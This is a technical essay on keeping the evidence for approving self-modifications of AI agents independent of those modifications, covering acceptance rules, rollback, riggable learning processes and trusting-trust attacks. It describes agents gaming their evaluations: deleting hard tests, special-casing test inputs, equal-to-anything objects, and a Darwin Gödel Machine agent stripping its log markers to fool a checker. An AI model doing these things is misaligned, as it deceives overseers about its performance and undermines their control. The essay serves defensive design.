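# Keeping the Evidence for an Update Independent of the Update in Self-Modifying Systems

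## Self-modifying systems and how their updates are approved

A self-modifying system is a computer system that produces changes to itself and then runs with the ones it keeps. Most current examples are AI agents. Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text and code, and it works through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. If it rewrites its own instructions, it follows the new version in later tasks.

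Some rewrites make the system worse, so each one has to be checked, usually with a set of tests. Because the tests are files and the agent edits files, a rewrite can also change the tests unless someone prevents it. If it does, a good result is weak evidence that the rewrite improved the system.

I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines as early as the 1960s. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to remove the bad ones by hand, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would use a mathematical proof instead of a user to approve changes. Most current systems use a test score.

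### What an update can change

Ren and colleagues divide an agent into the model and the scaffold around it. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set by training. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, contains the prompts (standing instructions), the memory (notes from earlier tasks), the tools the model can call, and the control code that runs the loop. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Ordinary agents have all these parts too, but *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-modifying agents by which parts they can alter on their own.

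Updates also differ in how far their effects reach. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested code. The agent might add a line to its prompt telling it to run the tests first. It might instead change the rule that picks its next training examples, so that more of them show this mistake and its correction. Or it might change the procedure that revises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment with a search over several alternatives. The prompt edit affects how the agent does its tasks, while the new procedure affects every later revision of its training.

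Whether an update counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that a model does not modify itself when outside engineers retrain it, but that the model and its training software, treated as one system, may do so. Koch also separates the rules a system runs on, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for judging the changes. Approval depends on keeping the criteria separate, because a system can safely have great freedom to change its rules and still need a criterion that stays fixed while a change is being judged.

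*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) treats the checks an agent runs on its own work before it stops as an editable part of the harness. It places the grading scripts that determine whether a new harness is better in read-only storage outside the agent's reach.

### One round of approval

The incumbent is the version of the system now in use. A proposed change to it, or the version that would result, is called an update or candidate until it is accepted. Shah and Kathrotia describe the improvement loop as diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying those that pass. Pu and colleagues use nearly the same four stages. A finer division is more useful for examining whether the evidence is independent of the update: propose, freeze, test, decide, install, and then keep or restore.

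The proposer is whatever generates candidate updates, and it is often the incumbent itself. This is fine as long as proposing an update does not include the power to accept it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes such a system, in which the agent writes a new behavioural rule for itself and the surrounding software controls whether the rule persists.

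The same work notes that a candidate has to be running for a trial to measure anything. A running agent can save notes, install programs and edit its own files, so the version that finishes the tests may differ from the version that started them, and the version that goes into service may differ from both. Freezing addresses this by keeping the candidate unchanged between testing and the decision. In practice, the tester saves a complete copy (weights, prompts, memory, tools, code), runs the tests on disposable duplicates, and then installs either the saved copy or nothing.

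Testing uses a criterion and an evaluator, which are easy to confuse. The criterion is the standard for what counts as better, such as "fixes real bugs correctly". The evaluator is the set of tests, graders and code that turns behaviour into scores meant to measure that standard. Either can be flawed while the other is sound. Many designs also reserve an audit set of test cases, which the proposer never sees, for the acceptance decision.

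A score means little without a comparison, and the natural one is the score of the version being replaced, under the same conditions. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), whenever the agent tries an edit to its own weights, the previous night's version attempts the same tasks with the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a task. The result is a paired difference, the edited version's score minus the previous version's, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

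The acceptance rule turns scores into a decision. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, use a simple one. Let *b* be the incumbent's score on a hidden audit and *c* the candidate's. The system accepts the candidate if

*c* ≥ *b* − *δ*, where *δ* = max(*δ*<sub>min</sub>, *ρ*|*b*|).

Here *δ* is an allowance for small losses, set to the larger of a fixed minimum and a fraction *ρ* of the incumbent's score. The rule blocks clear losses but does not require a gain, so it allows some false promotions, which are accepted updates that bring no real improvement. A stricter rule would require evidence that *c* exceeds *b*, but it would need more testing and miss more real improvements.

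If the system accepts the candidate, it installs it as the new incumbent. If not, the old version stays, and the effect of the rejection depends on how much of the old version the system keeps. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the agent could rewrite both its tests and its working code, and a rejection kept the earlier state of both. Had the system restored only the code, the rejected candidate's tests would have remained and inflated the next candidate's results.

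Trouble can also show up after installation. Rollback authority is the power to restore an earlier version without the current version's consent or help.

### An update that deletes tests

Suppose a coding agent faces 100 tests, 60 easy and 40 hard. The incumbent passes 54 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones, which makes 70. It proposes an update that would, on average over repeated runs, pass 88% of the easy tests and 30% of the hard ones. The update is worse on both kinds. It also deletes 30 of the hard tests, and if the deleted ones are typical of the hard tests in general, the scores come out like this:

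| Version and test suite | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, all 100 tests | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70.0% |
| Candidate, all 100 tests | 52.8 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 64.8% |
| Candidate, 70 remaining tests | 52.8 of 60 | 3 of 10 | 79.7% |
| Incumbent, 70 remaining tests | 54 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 82.9% |

A rule that compares the new score with the stored one accepts the update because the score rose from 70.0 to 79.7. That 9.7-point rise combines a real loss of 5.2 points with a gain of 14.9 points from the shorter test suite, and the two can't be separated using the final score alone.

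Running the incumbent on the shortened suite would expose this particular update, since the incumbent scores 82.9% there, but the same check would miss others. Another candidate, which passes 95% of easy tests and 30% of hard ones, scores 69% on the full suite and loses to the incumbent, but scores 85.7% on the shortened suite and wins. The deletion changed what the comparison measures, and running both versions on the same tests cannot correct that.

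*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a real case in which a developer's coding assistant removed a test file instead of fixing the bug. The study gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that no honest solution could pass, and told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the tasks in one set. Those models are now several generations old, and the rates will have changed. The study also tested agents on assigned tasks, not on modifying themselves. But an agent that edits its own test suite could weaken it in the same way, even without bad intent. For example, a cleanup that removes slow or unreliable tests may well remove mostly hard ones.

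### Dependence that is wanted and dependence that is not

Evidence for an update is independent if the candidate's score depends only on how good the candidate is, apart from chance. A score unrelated to the candidate would be useless. One way to check for independence is to imagine two candidates that would do equally well in real use, one of which also deletes tests. Their expected scores should be equal, and any gap between them is unwanted dependence. The condition has exact mathematical forms, but this informal one is enough to sort the four ways in which it fails.

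An update can change how behaviour is measured, so that the behaviour gets the wrong score. The crudest method is to edit the grading script or fabricate its logs. Other methods leave the script unchanged. For example, Zhong and colleagues found models that wrapped their answers in objects programmed to count as equal to anything, so a test comparing the answer with the correct value reported a match.

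An update can also change the criterion or the choice of tests. Every test may still be marked correctly, as in the deletion example, where the candidate passed 79.7% of the remaining tests. An agent that writes its own tests can get the same effect by writing easy ones or lowering its pass mark. Guo and colleagues found agents whose self-assigned scores stayed high while their real performance was poor.

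Overfitting to earlier test results is harder to see, because nobody tampers with anything. Suppose the proposer produces twenty candidates, each as good as the incumbent, and each pass or fail is an independent chance event with the incumbent's pass rates of 90% on easy tests and 40% on hard ones. The best of the twenty will score about 77 on average, so a system that accepts whatever beats 70 will accept a candidate that was only lucky. *PACE* (2026) describes this as normal for self-improving agents, which reuse one small test set every round, keep whatever looks better, and so accumulate changes that are noise. A proposer that sees detailed scores can make the problem worse, since it can tailor candidates to the quirks of those particular tests.

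Finally, a candidate may behave differently because it is being tested. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) list this among the threats to independent evaluation in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. Even a simple program can do it. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, some programs checked whether the input was the one in the test and, if so, returned the answer the test required. Freezing the candidate does not prevent this, because a frozen program can contain the instruction to act one way under test and another way in use.

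A defence against one of these routes may do nothing about the others. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them but could still pass by writing programs that recognised the test inputs. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks, since agents legitimately use tests to debug. Guo and colleagues avoid some of that loss by letting the agent keep its own tests for debugging and using a separate hidden audit, which returns only "accept" or "reject", to determine what goes into service.

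### Testing, acceptance and rollback

The testing, the acceptance rule and the means of rollback therefore have to stay outside an update's control, both direct and indirect. An update's writable set is everything it can change, either directly or through a dependency. A grading script in read-only storage is still exposed if it calls a library that the update can rewrite.

Suppose the engineers protect only the acceptance rule, which requires a score above 70. If a candidate shortens the test suite and then scores 79.7 on it, the candidate meets the rule as written and is accepted.

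If only the testing is protected, the candidate gets its true score of 64.8. But the pass mark is in a settings file, and the update lowers it to 60, so the candidate is wrongly approved even though its score is accurate. Gong and colleagues therefore ask that changes to evaluators and update procedures go to an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. They add that a separate verifier does not guarantee independence, because two evaluators can miss the same errors.

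Protecting only rollback keeps a good copy of the old version safe, but operators have no reason to restore it. They see the same altered test results, which show the best score the system has ever had.

Rollback is necessary even with sound tests and a sound approval rule, because tests miss things. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated benchmark tasks led a self-improving system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Someone who finds such a fault months later needs an earlier version and a way to restore it that the faulty version could not have deleted, overwritten or blocked.

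## How to tell whether an update can influence the evidence about it

Exact tests for influence come from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each way an episode might go. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often have the agent learn one from people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an agent may steer the people it learns from towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

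The paper is about learned reward functions and does not discuss approving updates. Its definitions are easier to follow in that setting, but they need adapting to apply to updates, and the fit is loose in places.

### Learning processes as causal graphs

An agent follows a policy *π*, a rule for choosing each action given what has happened so far. The environment *μ* determines what the agent observes after each action, possibly with some chance involved. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior *ξ*, which gives each possible environment a probability. A complete run produces a history *h* of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process *ρ* as anything that gives each reward function *R* a probability once the history is complete:

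*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

The definition is broad enough to cover asking a person, reading a file or counting votes.

A causal graph of this process has an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. In the general case, arrows run from the policy and the environment to the history, and from the history to the reward function, so there is a path from the policy to the reward function. In the better design, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment, and there is no path to it from the policy. The agent can still learn about the reward function from the history, because the history contains information about which environment it is in. Its actions affect what it learns about the reward function, but not the reward function itself.

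A process is *uninfluenceable* if it fits the better graph. Formally, there must be some rule *η* that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every history

*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) · *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*).

The last factor is ordinary Bayesian updating about the environment, and the policy appears nowhere in the first.

A weaker condition concerns only averages. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of all the reward functions, each weighted by its probability after history *h*. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in a run, the expected final value of *e*(*h*) is the same under every policy. If the agent can shift that expectation through its actions, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false.

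### A child asks a parent about a career

In the paper's running example, a child is choosing between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, since banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn reward. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts the reward function that parent names. This rule stays the same throughout, and only the prior over the parents' answers changes.

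Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The process is then uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about what the parents think and asking either of them reveals it.

Now suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, so that all four combinations have probability 1/4. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, which we can prove by contradiction. Assume that some rule *η* assigns a reward function to the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

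- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two worlds remain equally likely: this one, and the one in which both parents say "banker". The child is now certain of the banker function. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both do, so *η* must assign the banker function to this world.
- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning forces *η* to assign the doctor function to this world.

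No rule can do both. In that world, the child's choice of parent settles the career.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
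| They agree, either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent, all four combinations equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, so recording how often each choice leads to each outcome can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to ask the counterfactual question of whether the other choice would have led to a different reward function in the same world.

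### Why "no shift on average" is too weak

Under an unriggable process, the average reward function is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. None of the agent's possible actions can therefore change the expected value of that average.

Bayesian beliefs have the same property. For a hypothesis *H* and a possible observation *E*,

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*H* | *E*) *P*(*E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*) *P*(not *E*),

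so the average of the possible later beliefs equals the present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule that name and drew the consequence that nobody can plan to become more confident of a fixed proposition. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that an update is good and thinks it has a 90% chance of passing a test. If a pass would raise that confidence to 85%, a failure has to lower it to 35%, because 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. An engineer who expects to end up more confident whatever the result has made a mistake, or is watching a test that the update can affect.

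The rule constrains only the average, so an agent can still change its task when the process is unriggable, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin flip decides which side an agent plays. Ordinarily, an agent playing white gets a reward if white wins, and an agent playing black gets one if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will want to swap, because swapping reverses its task on either side, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

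*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a related result from economics. A prosecutor must report the outcome of an investigation honestly but may choose which investigation to run. The judge starts 30% sure of guilt and convicts at 50% or more. An investigation that always finds the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor picks one that flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's belief to 50% and the judge convicts. Without a flag, the belief falls to zero. The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but the conviction rate has doubled from 30% to 60%.

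This second example even satisfies the stronger condition, since guilt is a fixed fact and the judge updates on the evidence correctly. An acceptance rule for updates also has a threshold, so a proposer that picks the tests could get more of its updates accepted without falsifying any results or biasing the average belief about the updates. Someone other than the proposer should therefore choose the tests, even where the criterion is uninfluenceable.

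### Accepting a loss under every reward function

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose that in the third version of the career example, where the child knows both answers, asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever reward function applies. Asking the father now earns 1 more than asking the mother under both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against 0). The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker function and a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a reward of 1.

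Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that for any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions (by a mapping that preserves weighted averages) so that the best policy accepts a guaranteed loss. A riggable process may not have this fault with its actual reward functions, but its structure does not rule the fault out.

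The update that deleted 30 hard tests behaves the same way. It would score lower than the incumbent under any fixed weighting of easy and hard tests, but it raised its score by changing the weighting.

The paper's Theorem 4 states that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Because the averages are equal, each policy has the same expected reward under both processes, so both lead to the same optimal behaviour.

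An engineer who has shown only that a process is unriggable still has to check what it is learning about, because the matching process may learn reward functions that nobody intended. For the version with independent parents, the construction assigns "3/2 banker minus 1/2 doctor" to the world in which both parents say "banker", and an even mixture to the worlds in which they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child averages one world of each kind and gets exactly the banker function, as before, but neither parent ever recommended "3/2 banker minus 1/2 doctor".

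### Making a process uninfluenceable

The paper also gives a general repair, which it explains with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function, but an agent told to use whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. The repair is to tell the agent to use what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what would otherwise have been there.

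The formal version takes any learning process *ρ* and a fixed default policy *π*. For each environment, it works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions *ρ* would derive from them:

*P*(*R* | *η*<sub>*π*</sub>, *μ*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *π*, *μ*) · *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula, so the result is uninfluenceable.

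Armstrong and colleagues compared the two designs in a simulated 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one step above the agent and a stethoscope one step below it. The father stands next to the agent, and the mother stands two steps away on the other side. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every step subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and treats the two functions as equally likely if it asks neither. A counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have got by walking straight to the mother. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, over 1,000 training runs per setting.

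| What the parents would answer | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because the answer counts only after she gives it. In the second, it avoids both parents because asking would make the doctor function certain. It takes the money instead and credits itself with half of the banker's reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and makes a mistake whenever the parents disagree.

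The experiment favours the counterfactual agent by construction because it defines the mother's answer as correct. It illustrates the faults but doesn't measure how common they are. The second setting does have a practical counterpart. An approval system that gives partial credit for missing results rewards updates that stop tests from running.

Saving a copy of the tests before the proposer begins work keeps that copy independent of the update. If a candidate performs worse but deletes the tests that would show it, running it on the saved copy would expose the loss. Evidence that does not exist yet, such as the opinions of people who will use the new version, is harder to keep independent. For such evidence, a counterfactual score requires predicting what those people would have said if the system had not influenced them.

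*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that such predictions depend on causal mechanisms that work the same way in the real and the hypothetical course of events. The paper also discusses an alternative in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed but hidden reward function. The designer then has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is given the true reward function, because the agent never observes that function and so can't learn these likelihoods from data. An assumption that people respond rationally, for example, does not cover feedback that the agent has tampered with.

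Both designs can also ignore a genuine correction. A counterfactual agent may disregard a change its users made if they would not have made it under the default policy. Neither design stops an agent from seeking information in harmful ways, and the same work gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

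### From reward functions to updates

The translation pairs up the two settings as follows.

| Learning a reward function | Approving an update |
|---|---|
| Policy | The proposer's choices, including everything in the update |
| Environment | Facts the update cannot change, such as what users need and how well each candidate would serve them |
| History | The record of proposals, test runs and results when the decision is due |
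| Reward function | The scoring function: which tests count, how graders mark them and how the marks combine |
| Learning process | Whatever settles which scoring function applies |

An engineer can check for influence by drawing an arrow from each component to those it affects, then looking for any path from the update to the scoring function. Paths from the update to the score through the candidate's behaviour are necessary for testing.

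The career example also applies here. Suppose a proposer can choose which of two test suites will judge its update. If the suites are always equally strict, the choice makes no difference. If either might be the lenient one and the proposer cannot tell which, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Once the proposer learns from a few rounds of results which suite is lenient, the process becomes riggable, even though the testing code has not changed. An engineer therefore cannot determine which case applies from the code alone, and an answer from an early round may not hold later.

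The paper's setting matches this one only loosely. Its agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities and plans to maximise reward, whereas a proposer may have no plan at all. The definitions still apply because they describe what the proposer's choices can affect, not what it intends. The result about certain losses, however, assumes an agent that maximises reward. An acceptance rule that keeps high-scoring candidates can have a similar effect even when proposals are undirected, because it will keep those that happen to make the tests easier.

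Real systems also lack an agreed prior over environments. Engineers can check the graph for paths, but they can rarely calculate whether the expected scoring function changes.

More seriously, an update can corrupt the scoring function's input without changing the function itself, for instance by forging a log. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's input as a separate problem. The conditions above don't rule out this kind of tampering, or scores that are high by chance.

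Finally, an evaluator may score versions too high, which matters only if the size of the error differs between them. If it overrates every version by 5 points, the error cancels when the acceptance rule subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's. If it overrates the incumbent by 2 points and the candidate by 8, a candidate that is really 4 points worse will look 2 points better. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated this uneven overrating and found that it led an acceptance rule to approve harmful updates. Correcting each candidate's score against a separately controlled reference procedure prevented those approvals. The simulation used a simplified model and no real agents.

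### How much the visible evidence can settle

Some tests that an update cannot influence, such as a coin flip, also reveal nothing about the update. Guo and colleagues give a limit on how well any acceptance rule can do with the evidence it has. They state this limit for evidence the agent itself can see, such as its own test results.

Let *P*<sub>+</sub> be the probability distribution of that evidence when the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and *P*<sub>−</sub> its distribution when the candidate is worse. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any single event. It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce evidence with identical distributions, and 1 if the evidence always tells them apart. Let *α* be the probability of rejecting a good candidate and *β* the probability of accepting a bad one. Then

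*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV.

The proof takes a few lines. Any rule that decides from the evidence accepts on some set *A* of possible results and rejects on the rest. So

*α* = 1 − *P*<sub>+</sub>(*A*) and *β* = *P*<sub>−</sub>(*A*),

and adding the two gives

*α* + *β* = 1 − [*P*<sub>+</sub>(*A*) − *P*<sub>−</sub>(*A*)].

The difference in brackets can't exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference over all sets. A randomized rule is a mixture of rules like this one, so the limit holds for it too.

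If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. A rule that rejects 5% of good candidates must accept at least 75% of bad ones. The agent cannot get below this limit by studying the same evidence more carefully, because the limit applies to every way of using that evidence.

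Some rules reach the limit. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics* (2024) include an example that applies here. Suppose that bad candidates get scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, and good ones between 0 and 2. The distance between the two distributions is 1/2. A rule that accepts only scores above 1 never accepts a bad candidate and rejects half of the good ones, so its error rates add up to 1/2, which is the limit.

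Influence over the tests can shrink the distance between the results of good and bad candidates. If bad candidates come with tests they are sure to pass, their results look like good candidates' results and the distance falls towards zero.

Under this limit, evidence an agent produces about itself can still be reliable when good and bad candidates leave clearly different traces, because the distance is then large and the bound allows low error rates. Someone has to estimate that distance for each system, since the formula does not supply it. Guo and colleagues add that the limit does not show that their hidden audit is the smallest or only remedy. An outside signal helps only to the extent that it separates good candidates from bad ones.

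The two error rates also don't account for what fraction of proposals are bad. If both rates are 0.4 and one proposal in ten is good, then out of 100 proposals the rule accepts 6 good ones and 36 bad ones, so about 86% of the accepted updates make the system worse.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of limit. No rule that always reaches a verdict can be right about every candidate, even if it can read the candidate's entire program. A candidate can contain a copy of the rule, compute the rule's verdict on itself, and then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected, which makes either verdict wrong. Guarantees are possible if the rule only has to judge a bounded score, such as performance within a fixed number of steps, but a series of accepted updates can raise that score every time while true performance falls.

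## Deciding what an update may write

Checking for paths from an update to its scoring function requires a complete list of what the update can change. The list starts with the prompts, memory, tools and control code that file permissions allow the agent's account to edit. It also includes every program that reads an editable file, because the program may behave differently once the file changes.

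### Listing the writable set

An engineer can build the writable set in rounds. The first round lists everything the update can edit directly. Each later round adds whatever depends on something already listed, until a round adds nothing new. The candidate's score will always be in the set, and should be. It is a problem if the set also contains any part of the evaluator, the acceptance rule or the means of rollback.

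An engineer can often find such parts faster by working backwards from the decision. If a script accepts a candidate whenever a number in a results file passes a threshold, the engineer asks which program writes that number, which libraries the program loads, which logs it reads and which program writes those logs. The engineer asks the same questions about the file that holds the threshold. Each branch of the search ends when it reaches something the update cannot alter.

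| What the update changes | How the change reaches the verdict | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical library that the grader also loads | Looser rounding makes wrong answers match | Give the grader its own copy |
| The format of the agent's logs | The grader no longer finds the faults it looks for | Record events outside the agent's code |
| The style of the agent's answers | A language model acting as grader prefers certain wording | Grade the finished work, without the agent's commentary |
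| The tools that build the tests | The tests that run differ from the tests that people reviewed | Build the tests with separate tools |
| Notes and skills saved for later | Later training on the agent's work changes a model that also serves as grader | Keep a separate grader with fixed weights |

Permissions cannot stop an update from influencing the grader through the style of the agent's answers, because the grader has to read them. Removing the agent's formatting and commentary reduces this influence but does not eliminate it.

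An agent that can write only notes can still change a model's weights over several rounds. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. The shortcut earns a high score, later workflows reuse it, and a model trained on those workflows may learn it.

### A self-improving agent that removed its markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which a log format was the weak point. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could rewrite their own code but not the process that maintained the archive and picked the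 next agent to modify, which Zhang and colleagues kept fixed to save computation.

A side experiment was meant to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model the agents used. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers, whose presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding such imitation and, once its logs were clean, up to 1 more for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average over three tasks.

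Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had stopped writing the markers, so the checking function could no longer detect imitation. The agent had been told to leave the markers alone, and it could not see the checking function. Its edit replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool's name, input and result. A reviewer could easily take this edit for routine cleanup.

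Hiding the checking function helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw more of this behaviour when agents could read it. But the function relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote, and updates were allowed to change those markers. A safer design would record tool calls in the software that executes them, outside the agent, and compare that record with the tool calls reported in the model's output.

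However, a ban on editing the logging code would also have blocked useful changes. The second-best agent, number 96, scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Its lineage first improved the logging so that the agent could recognise invented tool calls, then tried ways to fix them, such as deleting them from the output. If the evaluator has a separate record, agents can still make such changes to their own logs.

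### Tools that build their successors

Reading an update's source code is not enough if the tools that build it are compromised. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed this with a compiler, which translates source code into an executable file. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version builds the next.

Thompson began with a harmless case. To make the compiler recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler puts it into the next one it compiles.

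The attack uses the same inheritance:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and added a secret password to it.
2. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. This code had to be able to reproduce itself.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler and restored the clean source.

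From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another compromised compiler. Nobody could find the fault by reading the source of either program. Examining the executable did not help either, because, according to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the compiler had also rigged the disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable form. Thompson pointed out that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack, and that it gets harder to detect at lower levels.

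The compromised compiler builds its own replacement. If an agent packages its successor, compiles the tests, or writes the summary of changes that reviewers read, the tools it uses for that work also belong on the list.

### Checking a compiler with a different compiler

Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely write themselves. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains a less drastic answer, diverse double-compiling, and credits the idea to Henry Spencer. The method needs the suspect executable *A*, its source code, the source code of the parent compiler that supposedly built it, and a second compiler *T*.

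1. Use *T* to compile the parent's source. Call the result *X*.
2. Use *X* to compile the source of *A*. Call the result *Y*.
3. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

*X* and the original parent usually contain different machine code, because different compilers built them. But they come from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical files from identical input. If *Y* equals *A*, the source accurately describes *A*. A mismatch needs investigating, because the cause may be an attack or something harmless, such as a timestamp.

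The method requires that *T* can compile the parent's source, that the parent always gives the same output for the same input, and that *T* contains no hidden code that would interfere with this particular check. *T* can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. An attacker would have to compromise both *A* and *T*, and the defender can choose *T* after the attack. Wheeler supports the method with a formal proof and demonstrations on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

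A match shows only that people can learn what *A* does by reading its source. They still have to read it to find out whether *A* is harmless.

The check is also weaker if the second compiler resembles the first. Developers of the GNU Mes compiler rebuilt it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because the systems shared many components and all three builds used GCC.

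For a self-modifying agent, this method suits the ordinary software around the model, including the tools that build the tests. It is harder to apply to the model itself, because repeated training runs rarely produce identical weights. It also can't show whether a grader's judgement is sound.

### Agents that write their own tests

The most direct way to put the evaluator in the writable set is to let the agent write the tests. Guo and colleagues studied this with five Atari games. Each run began with a weak game-playing program and some tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and their results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The model's weights did not change.

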